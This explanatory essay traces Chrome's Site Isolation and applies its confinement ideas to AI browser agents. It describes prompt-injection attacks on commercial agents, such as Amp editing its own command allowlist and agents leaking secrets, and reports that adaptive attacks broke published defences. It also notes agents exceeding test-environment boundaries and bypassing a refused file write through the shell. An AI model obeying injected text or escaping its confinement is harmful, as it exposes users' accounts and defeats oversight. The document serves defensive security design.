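Browser extensions weakened Site Isolation because many of them requested data from other sites through scripts they inserted into web pages. These requests came from the page's renderer, so the browser process couldn't distinguish them from an attacker's and had to allow both. Chrome's engineers asked extension developers to send such requests from the extension's own process instead. By October 2019, the share of users whose extensions still weakened the protection had fallen from 14% to 2%.

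### What it cost

Site Isolation took five years. About 350 people worked on it, changing or adding roughly 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. Splitting OpenSSH was a far smaller job, and its programmers didn't have to keep millions of other people's web pages working.

Reis and colleagues measured the effect on users by comparing equal groups of Windows users with and without Site Isolation for two weeks in October 2018.

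| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers open, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Page openings that switch process | 5.73% | 56.0% |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same for back and forward navigation, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Site Isolation raised total memory use by only 9–13%, because the additional processes divided up work that the browser was already doing. Page-load latency rose by less than 2.25%. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network, and by keeping one spare process ready. Back-button navigation slowed more because the browser often has those pages stored already, so there is no network wait to hide the delay.

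Some pages had higher overhead than these averages. When the engineers loaded single pages in an otherwise empty browser, the worst of them needed ten renderers and used 89% more memory. Overhead was lower in normal use because people usually have several tabs open, and the tabs can share renderers.

### Getting the timers back

Before Site Isolation, browser makers tried to make Spectre harder to carry out. The attack depends on precise timing, so most of them made the clocks available to scripts less accurate. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a feature for sharing memory between parallel scripts, because a script could use it to build its own clock. This disrupted legitimate web applications such as AutoCAD. Reis and colleagues also considered the approach weak, because scripts have many other ways to build a precise clock, and attackers can amplify the signal until a coarse clock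 is good enough.

Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block the instruction patterns that Spectre exploits. New variants of the attack kept appearing, and some of the compiler changes slowed certain workloads by up to 15%. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

Site Isolation is built on the assumption that the attack will succeed, so it leaves little data about other sites in the memory a script could read. Where it is on, Chrome therefore gives scripts back their precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer and removes the compiler changes. Confinement let the engineers restore some of a script's abilities, although confining a component usually means removing them.

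### Bugs before and after

Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and read another origin's documents. Site Isolation would mitigate such bugs when the two documents belong to different sites. In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the policy. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation mitigated both bugs.

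The decline from nine to two is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and researchers may have looked elsewhere once these bugs became less valuable. The engineers expected attention to shift to what Site Isolation doesn't cover. Chrome still loads images and media from other sites into the renderer, and in the period after the launch the engineers counted 14 bugs that let an attacker steal them. They also counted five that used timing to learn something about a frame in another process.

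### Where the protection is thinner

Two origins within one site can share a process. If a company runs its shop and its public forum on different subdomains, a compromised renderer showing the forum can reach the shop's data. Chrome has an experimental setting that isolates every origin, but it breaks pages that depend on document.domain and may slow the browser down.

Coverage on Android is narrower because phones have less memory. In 2019, Chrome for Android isolated only websites where users entered passwords, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory, which increased memory use by 3–5%. It has since added sites that users sign in to through another company's login service and sites that request isolation. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* describes a stricter mode for people at high risk, such as journalists and elected officials, which isolates all sites on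 devices with at least 4 GB. Without it, Chrome isolates a site only if the user has logged in or submitted a form there. The remaining sites can share renderers that aren't locked to any site, and the Chromium project acknowledges that some of its checks on stored data can't protect an isolated site from such a renderer. Android's WebView component, which apps use to display web pages, has no Site Isolation. Mozilla's Firefox turned on its own version by default on Android in January 2026, according to a forum thread titled *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026).

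The design also depends on the operating system to keep processes apart. Some attacks related to Spectre read data from other processes or from the kernel. Reis and colleagues left them out of their threat model because only the makers of operating systems and processors can defend that boundary.

### Do attackers need a second exploit?

A renderer bug alone should now give an attacker only one site's data. To reach other sites or the computer itself, the attacker needs another bug. Reports of real attacks mostly fit this, though they cover only detected attacks.

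In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, flaws that attackers used before a patch was available (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022. The group took this as a sign that browser defences are working, but thought attackers had also become better at hiding, which would also lower the count.

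All the sandbox escapes the group identified in 2025 exploited components of the operating system or the hardware, which Chrome relies on but doesn't control, and none was generic to the browser sandbox. On Windows, attackers used a flaw in how Chrome validated handles, the numbers Windows programs use to refer to open resources. A compromised renderer could obtain handles that let it inject code into more privileged processes. On Android, attackers combined a bug in Chrome's renderer with one in a graphics library and another in the graphics driver. So attackers who wanted access beyond the renderer did use additional bugs.

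Public reports don't always make clear whether attackers used a sandbox escape. In June 2026, Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* reported that attackers were combining a newly patched Chrome flaw with a sandbox escape, while other coverage said only that they might have been. An attacker might not try to escape the renderer if the data he wants is on the site he has compromised or, on a phone, on another site that shares its process.

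Google has added another boundary inside the renderer, around V8, the engine that compiles and runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every Chrome exploit caught in the wild from 2021 to 2023 began by corrupting memory in a renderer, and 60% of those flaws were in V8, according to a post by V8's developers. Most V8 flaws are subtle errors in logic, which a safer programming language would not prevent. The developers therefore confined the code that V8 runs to one region of the renderer's memory. PriSC's *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the change as a move "from compiler correctness to runtime containment". According to its documentation, the sandbox is meant to stop an attacker who can change anything inside that region from corrupting memory outside it. It doesn't try to stop the attacker from reading memory outside the region, so Chrome still needs Site Isolation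 to protect other sites' data.

The slides for OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024) predicted that a typical attack through V8 would now need three bugs: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one in Chrome's main sandbox. They left open how hard the additional bug would be to find. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, a 2026 account by the security research team Calif, provides one example, an attack that used five flaws. The team needed three to take over the renderer, including one to escape the V8 sandbox and one to obtain information for that escape. The other two got them into the graphics process, which has more privileges than the renderer but is still restricted.

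Three people built this attack in three months, working part-time, with AI models doing much of the work. They estimated that a leading security firm would previously have needed six months to a year of full-time work. The researcher who found the bugs had almost no background in browser security. Each new boundary still forces attackers to find another bug, but AI models seem to be making each bug easier to find and exploit, so Chrome's engineers can't assume that a long exploit chain will remain hard to build.

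### The component Chrome does not distrust

Chrome's developer tools (DevTools) let programmers inspect a web page, change it and run scripts in it. Their interface, the DevTools front end, also runs in a renderer. But Chrome assumes that nobody ever compromises this renderer, so the browser process believes it if it claims to be making a request on behalf of example.com.

Chrome doesn't check which site the front end is acting for because, under Chromium's threat model, the check would add nothing in practice. The front end may act for every site in the page, so anyone who controlled it could already obtain the cookies and stored data of every origin there and run any script in any frame. Chrome instead keeps the front end in a separate process from web pages, so an attacker who takes over a page's renderer doesn't also gain control of the front end.

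A browser agent that can read and click in all of the user's tabs has a reach similar to that of DevTools. If it requests the text of her inbox, checking whether it may act for mail.com is useless, since she has let it act for every site she is logged in to. But its designers can't protect it the way Chrome protects DevTools, by keeping attackers' content out of its process. Like a renderer, the agent has to process strangers' pages, and text on a page may be enough to hijack it.

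The designers could instead have the browser limit the shopper's agent to the shop's site while it bought her shoes. The browser could then refuse the agent's request for her mail, as it refuses evil.com's request for mail.com's cookies. It would have to set this limit from outside the agent, before the agent read anything an attacker wrote, just as Chrome locks a renderer before the page loads.

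Chromium's argument also applies only to the same-origin policy. Even if an agent needs access to every site, a spending limit or a ban on accessing files on the disk would still restrict it after a hijacking. Neither would stop the profile attack, which takes place entirely on the shop's own site.

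## The proposal to treat the model as untrusted

A browser can hold an agent to one website only if its designers have decided not to rely on the agent's judgement. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, revised November 2026), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue that every agent developer should make that decision, treating the AI model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the software around it, as Chrome does with its renderer. They support training models to resist attacks, but they don't think training can be the only protection for users' accounts.

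Calling a model untrusted means that security must not depend on the model behaving well, even if no one expects it to be malicious. Chrome treats its renderer as untrusted, although the renderer handles most of the work of displaying a page. An untrusted model can likewise read, plan and propose actions, while a separate reference monitor checks each action against a policy. The model stays outside the trusted computing base, which includes the monitor.

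### Why training is not enough

Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. If a user tells her agent to tidy her inbox, the model has to guess whether she wants old messages deleted. If only the model's reading of the request determines what the agent may do, nothing stops the agent from acting on a wrong guess. Models are also fragile. The same model can behave differently on the same request, and removing the randomness doesn't help much, because an attacker can still change the input until he finds text that works.

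Some developers add a second model to guard the first. Christodorescu and colleagues object that this puts a probabilistic component inside the trusted computing base. Cryptography also relies on probability, but its designers can calculate the odds of failure from the difficulty of a mathematical problem, and nobody can do that for a language model. The guard may also read text the attacker wrote. Researchers have already got past both a model and its guard by combining attacks optimized against each.

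Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* similarly tells programmers that if an attacker can control any of a model's input, they must assume the attacker controls all of its output. Programmers therefore can't use a model to clean up a suspicious page before a more privileged component reads it. Unlike a decoded icon, which is only a grid of pixels, a summary in English can still contain instructions. The guidelines require programmers to parse a model's output in a sandbox or limit it to simple types, such as a list of numbers.

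### Three mechanisms

Christodorescu and colleagues propose three mechanisms, and describe each as an unsolved research problem.

Developers have trained models to separate instructions from data by ignoring instructions in text marked as data, but attackers have found ways around this training. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of the separation. A strict version would stop an agent from learning how to use a programming interface from its documentation. An attacker can also do harm without giving any instructions. If a user asks her agent to pay a plumber, and an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent will pay the attacker even though it followed only her instructions.

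Software would translate the user's request into a formal least-privilege policy, which allows only what the task needs, and a reference monitor would enforce it. Most of the difficulty is in the translation.

Access control decides whether an agent may open the user's mail. Information-flow control also labels the contents and tracks where they go afterwards. This works well in conventional programs, where engineers can trace how each value was computed. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries every label of its input. Once an agent has read the user's mail and a stranger's review, everything it writes must be treated as both private and untrusted, and a strict rule would stop it from sending anything to anyone.

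Researchers are looking for finer labels, either by removing an input and rerunning the model to see whether its action changes, or by tracing each input's influence inside the model. Such systems also need exceptions, so that a user can release a piece of private data or accept an untrusted document for a stated purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that a signature from a known author could help justify an exception, though it proves only who wrote the document, not that it is safe.

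### Eleven attacks on real products

To support the proposal, Christodorescu and colleagues analyzed eleven attacks on commercial agents and asked which of five security principles each one violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance (nobody can alter the trusted computing base), secure information flow, and the human weak link (attackers can talk people into unsafe actions).

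One attack involved Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph that could edit the settings file listing the commands it could run without asking. An attacker could plant text that led the agent to add a command to the list and then run the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. This breaks the first of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, that nobody can tamper with it. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing agents from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edits.

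The paper's appendix describes nine of the attacks:

| Attack | What went wrong | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A script in an uploaded file stole the user's login token | Information flow, complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A command-line tool printed control codes that the terminal obeyed | Information flow, complete mediation |
| AI ClickFix | The agent ran a command copied from a web page | Information flow, least privilege, human weak link |
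| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The agent hid private data in a link for the user to click | Information flow, least privilege, complete mediation |
| AgentFlayer | The code editor Cursor leaked secrets after reading a ticket | Information flow, least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent made its file system public | Information flow, least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | The agent sent stored secrets to an attacker | Information flow, least privilege |
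| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Information flow |
| Amp | The agent edited its own settings | Information flow, tamper resistance |

All nine violated secure information flow, partly because Christodorescu and colleagues apply that principle broadly. They count a violation when data leaves by an unauthorized route and also when an agent acts on instructions from an unknown source, so nearly any prompt injection would qualify.

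The analysis explains the attacks better than it shows that the proposal would have stopped them. For Operator, Christodorescu and colleagues reject asking the user to confirm every page the agent opens, and recommend sandboxing or information-flow control, which they say nobody yet knows how to build for such models. Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, had already published eight of the nine attacks, so they are not a random sample. They show what skilled researchers can do to these products but don't measure how often criminals do it.

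### How often attacks still succeed

The case for assuming that a model has been fooled is stronger if attackers can usually fool one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden answers). The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but had typically tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs.

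Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs generated attacks, scored the model's responses and used the scores to write better attacks. These attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking off trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first of these two defences and 178 on the second.

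These results don't give a failure rate for commercial agents. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, whereas companies combine several. They also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

Companies' own figures are lower and vary a lot with the setting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. VentureBeat reported figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from its system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model). In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with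 extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

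### A thousand attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001, as for Opus 4.7, and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance was the same for a hundred attempts against the 99% guard, so making the model ten times harder to fool means only that the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

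The published figures make it possible to test the assumption of independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's results for three different numbers of attempts. The single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
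| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 10% |

The measured rates are all below the predictions, although the last row is too heavily rounded to prove much. The likely reason is that some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones. If nine out of ten scenarios were impossible to attack and each attempt on the tenth had a 1% chance of success, the average success rate would be 0.1% for one attempt. It would be about 6% after 100 attempts, close to what Anthropic measured, but only 10% after 1,000. We can't tell from the Opus 4.7 figures whether its true rate after 1,000 attempts is nearer 10% or 63%.

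But real attackers also have advantages. They can learn from failures, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. They can also practise in private on their own copy of a product, failing many times while they look for the weakest setting and for text that works. They can then place that text on a page that thousands of agents will read, where it can succeed many times. A developer who assumes that the model will be fooled at some point doesn't need to know which of these effects is larger.

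### Two rules of two

Chromium's Rule Of 2 gives programmers a test based on the same kind of assumption. Their code may not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. Chromium's engineers, who added the rule in 2019 according to Willison, had noticed that only about 5 of 130 public bugs of the highest severity were not obviously caused by memory corruption. They expect programmers to keep making such mistakes, so they require them to remove one of the three, which a programmer can do by using a safer language or moving the work into a sandbox. Chromium also lets code handle data with high privilege if there is cryptographic proof that the data came from a trusted company, such as Google.

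Meta applied the idea to agents in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

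An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them. Meta's third property is broader than the corresponding part of Willison's "lethal trifecta", which covers only ways to send data out. An agent that could only delete a user's files would have Meta's third property but not Willison's.

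Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this in three ways. Email-Bot could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run without private data, which removes B, though Meta suggests this only for a setting such as a test environment. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has read the draft, which restricts C. An agent can also change its configuration during a session, for example by researching something on the open web and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it accesses the company's internal systems.

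The two rules differ in how easily an engineer can check them. A reviewer can see which language code is written in and which process it runs in, but it is harder to determine whether an input is trustworthy. Email-Bot might accept mail only from the user's close friends, but a friend can forward a message from a stranger, and an attacker can take over a friend's account. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design following the rule can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it.

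The shopper's agent has all three properties, because it reads reviews, uses her accounts and spends her money. Under Meta's rule she would have to approve the purchase. If the agent also had to ask before changing her public profile, she could stop it from copying her address there. Having to approve the purchase would probably not protect her from the fake shop.

### Who writes the policy?

Browser engineers wrote the same-origin policy once, and it applies to every page and user. Enforcing it doesn't depend on why someone is visiting a website, and the browser can work out the origin from the address. An agent's security policy changes with each request, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard deriving that policy as an open problem.

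They point out that a system can reliably enforce only policies written in a formal language with an exact meaning. Such a policy also usually refers to a fixed list of possible actions, such as the requests that programs can make to an operating system. Agents fit neither condition well, because they combine tools as they go and can visit any address, and people want rules such as "do not share sensitive data", in which "sensitive" has no exact meaning.

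Ordinary computers also have layers, each of which checks the kinds of data and actions it can interpret. The operating system can stop a browser from writing to a folder but can't identify cookies, while the browser can control which website receives a cookie. An agent turns a user's sentence directly into clicks and commands, with no layer in between that can interpret both the sentence and the resulting actions.

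Consider again the request to buy running shoes for at most $120. It leaves several questions open:

- Does the limit include delivery?
- May the agent create an account at a shop the user has never visited?
- May it look up her shoe size in an old order confirmation in her mail?

If the policy allows the last of these, the mail attack may become possible again. If it doesn't, the agent may buy the wrong size or have to interrupt her. A reference monitor could enforce either policy perfectly, but that wouldn't show which one she wanted.

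Christodorescu and colleagues want a translator that turns requests into formal policies, with some guarantee of accuracy. Ideally, the policy would match the request for every action in every situation the agent could reach. No procedure can check this exactly, because the request is ambiguous. They therefore suggest research on defining the terms a request relies on, restricting how people phrase requests so that checks become more reliable, and measuring how far a translation might stray from the request. Existing systems usually have a language model do the translation and nobody verifies the result, so a system designed to distrust the model may still rely on a model to write its policies.

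The danger is smaller if the model writes the rules before the agent reads anything from strangers, as in the research system CaMeL, which fixes its plan first. An attacker then can't influence the policy, although the model can still misunderstand the user. But tasks change as agents carry them out. The shop might insist that the shopper confirm her email address, and the agent would then need access to her mail after reading the reviews. Someone or something has to decide whether to grant that access, even though an attacker's text in the reviews could have prompted the request.

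Even imperfect explicit policies have advantages. Engineers can explain why the monitor refused an action and check the policy against a specification. If they only tighten a policy, everything it used to forbid stays forbidden. Training does not guarantee this, because a new version of a model can improve on most tests and get worse on one, as Opus 5.5 did.

### If models become hard to fool

The best argument against building so many defenses around the model is that they may soon be unnecessary. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those tests reflected what real attackers could do, a shopper might be better off with a capable agent under few restrictions than with a heavily restricted one.

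A run of 129 failures is good evidence of progress but doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, because future attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. Schneier on Security says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, while developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

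Anthropic has the strongest published results but still argues that protection in the model isn't enough on its own. Better training has made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do grows as companies give agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and it now does so routinely. Better models could therefore leave the total risk unchanged or even raise it. The objection holds for an agent that only looks up opening hours, because a rare failure would do little harm, but it is much weaker for an agent that can use a bank account.

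Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes agents that went beyond the boundaries of their test environments in 2026 without an attacker directing them. A boundary must therefore withstand the model as well as outsiders. Sceptics conclude from such cases that confinement will fail, because a model good enough at finding flaws will find one in whatever confines it. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that a containment failure can come from paths the designers left open, such as a shared service that makes outside requests on an agent's behalf. They concede that closing every such path is difficult, particularly when the containment depends on large, general-purpose software. Chrome's engineers face a similar problem with the operating system beneath their sandbox.

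### What confinement costs

Christodorescu and colleagues accept that their approach takes engineering work, slows systems down and makes agents less useful. In response to AI ClickFix, for example, they suggest stopping agents from copying text from a browser into a terminal without the user's consent. Programmers often copy commands from web pages, so this restriction would either block ordinary work or make the user judge each command. They also suggest limiting a coding agent to the folders it is working on, but note that the folders it needs depend on the request.

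Chrome's history suggests that usefulness tends to take priority in these conflicts at first, as it did with Flash Player. But confinement can also make it safe to relax other restrictions. Site Isolation let Chrome return precise timers to scripts, and Anthropic similarly argues that agents need less supervision when they work inside a tight perimeter. How much a user gains depends on whether the agent can do the job inside that perimeter.

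### Process or operating system?

Comparing the model to a renderer suggests putting a wall around the agent and checking what crosses it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, think this comparison misses much of what an agent does. Their title refers to the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel has full control of the machine. Coding agents share files, processes and network connections among several activities, control access to them through a fixed set of tools, and keep memories and settings between sessions. Operating systems do these things too, so Li and colleagues argue that developers should judge agents by the protections that operating systems have.

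They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems and looked for them in current agents. Only 11 had a proper equivalent, and 65 were missing, most of them protections such as separate privilege levels, limits on resource use and records that the program can't alter. They then ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command line, because the check applied only to that tool and not to the whole process. All three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user. Assistants that an agent started to help with a task inherited all of the agent's permissions.

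The total of 65 gives each mechanism equal weight, although a missing privilege boundary is more serious than a missing quota, and Li and colleagues did the classification themselves. The experiments are stronger evidence than this total. The forbidden write through the command line is a clear failure of complete mediation, and a designer who thinks only about isolating the agent could overlook it.

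Li and colleagues agree with Christodorescu and colleagues on the central point that the reference monitor has to be outside the model, but they go further and argue that the agent itself should be divided. Provos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OpenSSH in 2003, when they divided the server because a sandbox around all of it would have permitted too much. Li and colleagues left browser agents out of their study, but the shopper's agent has the same weakness. It holds her mail, her bank and the shop in one session, so a sandbox around the whole agent would not separate a review on the shop's page from her mail.

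## Chrome's limits on its own browsing agent

In December 2025, as Google prepared to release an agent that clicks and types in Chrome, it published a design for confining it. Site Isolation already stops a compromised renderer from reading other sites' data, but Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explained that an agent needs its own limits because it has to work across sites, for example to collect ingredients on one and fill a shopping cart on another. If an attacker hijacks an agent that can act on any site, he can make it read the user's mail and paste it into a different site without exploiting any bug in the browser. Parker called this effectively a bypass of Site Isolation, and a severe one in a browser where the user is logged in to her accounts.

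The planner, a Gemini model, reads the page and proposes each action. Parker considers it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because the pages are untrusted. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that pushes a model to prefer the user's instructions over those on the page. Nasr and colleagues broke one version of spotlighting, so it makes sense that much of Chrome's design limits what the planner can do after an attacker has fooled it.

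### Two lists of origins

For each session, the design keeps two lists of origins, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read pages from *read-only* origins, and it may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. It gets web data only from listed origins and can pass that data only to read-writable ones.

If someone uses 20 websites, an agent that can read and write on all of them could carry data from any site to any other, along 20 × 19 = 380 routes. If the agent can read only the three sites a task needs and write on only one of them, two routes remain. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still use those two routes or move data within a single site.

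Chrome can enforce part of this by withholding data. If a page contains an iframe from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't send its contents to the model, so the model can't leak them or follow instructions in them. Site Isolation similarly keeps other sites' data out of the renderer's memory instead of relying on the renderer to ignore it.

The user can also share open pages with the agent. This works like the upload button in the 2008 design, where choosing a file granted permission to use it. For tools other than web pages, Chrome separates calls that read from calls that write and checks whether each call suits the task.

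### Admitting an origin

The planner can propose an origin for the lists but can't add one. A *gating function* decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. When the planner tries to open a new origin, a model makes that decision before Chrome starts loading the page. The same model checks the destination when a page redirects the agent. It receives no web content, so an attacker can't give it instructions through hidden text in a review.

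Chrome also checks addresses that the planner writes itself, because an address can carry data. If a hijacked agent opened an address on the attacker's site with the user's phone number at the end, the attacker's server would record the number when the request arrived, even if no such page existed. Chrome therefore allows model-written addresses only if they are already known and public. Presumably nobody has published an address containing the user's phone number, so the request fails. A link that the attacker wrote on his own page is less dangerous in this respect, since he can't put information in it that he doesn't have.

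### The User Alignment Critic

An agent can take a wrong action even on the right site, so a second Gemini model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action the planner has chosen serves the user's stated goal before Chrome carries it out. For example, the Critic should let the agent add a T-shirt to the cart if the user wants one. It receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered page content. Google took the idea partly from CaMeL and partly from the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model reads untrusted text and a separate model, which never receives that text, controls the tools.

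The objection that a guard model may read the attacker's text mostly doesn't apply to the Critic, but the Critic's input still describes an action chosen by a planner that an attacker may control. Parker claimed only that the web can't poison the Critic *directly*, and he didn't list what the metadata includes. If it includes the text the agent is about to type, an attacker might use that text to pass instructions to the Critic. Without that text, the Critic can't distinguish typing a shoe size from typing a home address.

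When the Critic rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. A hijacked planner could use the feedback to disguise its next attempt, so a strict limit on failures would matter. OpenSSH's monitor and Chrome's browser process can treat a single forbidden request as a sign of compromise. A rejection by the Critic is much weaker evidence of an attack, because a correctly working planner sometimes proposes an irrelevant action.

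### Confirmations and the injection classifier

The design brings in the user at three kinds of moment:

- Before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, Chrome requests her confirmation. It finds these sites by checking a list.
- Before Chrome signs in to a site with a password saved in Google Password Manager, she has to agree. The model has no direct access to the passwords.
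- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, the agent tries to pause. It then either gets her permission or leaves the step to her.

Chrome can easily detect when it is about to open a listed site or use a saved password. Detecting that a button on an unfamiliar website spends money is harder, and Parker promised only that the agent "will try to pause". He added that Google was still working on accuracy in edge cases. Google's *The new era of browsing* announced support for a common standard for purchases by agents, developed with companies such as Shopify and Etsy. If shops adopt it, Chrome might be able to identify a payment by its format instead of inferring it from the page.

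The password confirmation doesn't help when the user is already logged in, as our shopper is. All three kinds of confirmation also depend on people reading what they approve. Between confirmations, the shopper can follow a log of the agent's steps and pause or take over the task.

A classifier also checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection while the planner works. If it flags content as an attempt to manipulate the model, it blocks actions based on that content. Parker acknowledged that it can't flag everything. The classifier makes hijacking less likely but doesn't limit what a hijacked agent can do, so it isn't containment.

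### Fixed rules and model judgements

Parker described the address check and the list of sensitive sites as deterministic. The other classifications here follow from how he said the parts work.

| Part of the design | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding page content | Is this origin on the list? | Fixed rule |
| Gating function | Is this origin relevant to the task? | Model |
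| Address check | Is this model-written address known and public? | Fixed rule |
| User Alignment Critic | Does this action serve the user's goal? | Model |
| Sensitive sites | Is this site on Google's list? | Fixed rule, then the user |
| Saved passwords | Is Chrome about to sign in? | Fixed rule, then the user |
| Purchases and messages | Is this step consequential? | Partly a model, then the user |
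| Injection classifier | Is this page trying to manipulate the agent? | Model |

The most important entry is the gating function, because the fixed rule above it only enforces a list that a model has produced. In Site Isolation, the browser process compares a renderer's lock with the site whose data the renderer requested. The ordinary same-origin check is just as simple, and *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as an equation between two origins. The check always gives the same result for the same two origins, and it doesn't depend on why the user is visiting either page.

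Relevance has no such test. People could reasonably disagree about whether a parcel-tracking site is relevant to buying shoes, or whether the shopper's mail is, given that last year's order confirmation contains her size. A model may answer differently when the shopper phrases her request differently, and it can wrongly admit a site even when there is no attacker. An attacker can also give his site a name that sounds relevant.

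Engineers also lose the ability to check the whole mechanism. Parker argued that engineers will be able to audit origin sets and reason about them within the browser. This holds for enforcement, since they can verify that Chrome kept the agent to its list, but they can't verify in the same way that the list was right. The gating function also puts a language model inside the trusted computing base, and nobody can test a language model as completely as Anderson required.

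Google could hardly have used an equality check instead, because it would have stopped the agent from carrying the ingredients to the shopping cart. People can write a fixed list of sites in advance when they know which ones a job needs. Google's help page *Gemini in Chrome* describes settings that let administrators list the addresses where the agent may and may not act. Such lists might suit a company whose staff use the same ten applications, but a shopper may not know which shop has her shoes until the agent finds it.

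Even an imperfect gate reduces the damage, because a mistake by the gating function gives the agent access to one site it shouldn't reach, while a hijacked planner with no gate can reach every site.

### The shoe purchase

The shopper asks for running shoes for at most $120, and the planner proposes the shop where she has an account. The gating function approves the shop, so the agent may now read, click and type there. The agent opens a product page that includes the attacker's review.

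The design handles the mail attack best. If the classifier misses the hidden instructions, the planner proposes opening her mail. The gating model receives the request for shoes and the proposal to open a mail site, but not the review, so it will probably refuse. The attack then fails even though the attacker has fully hijacked the planner.

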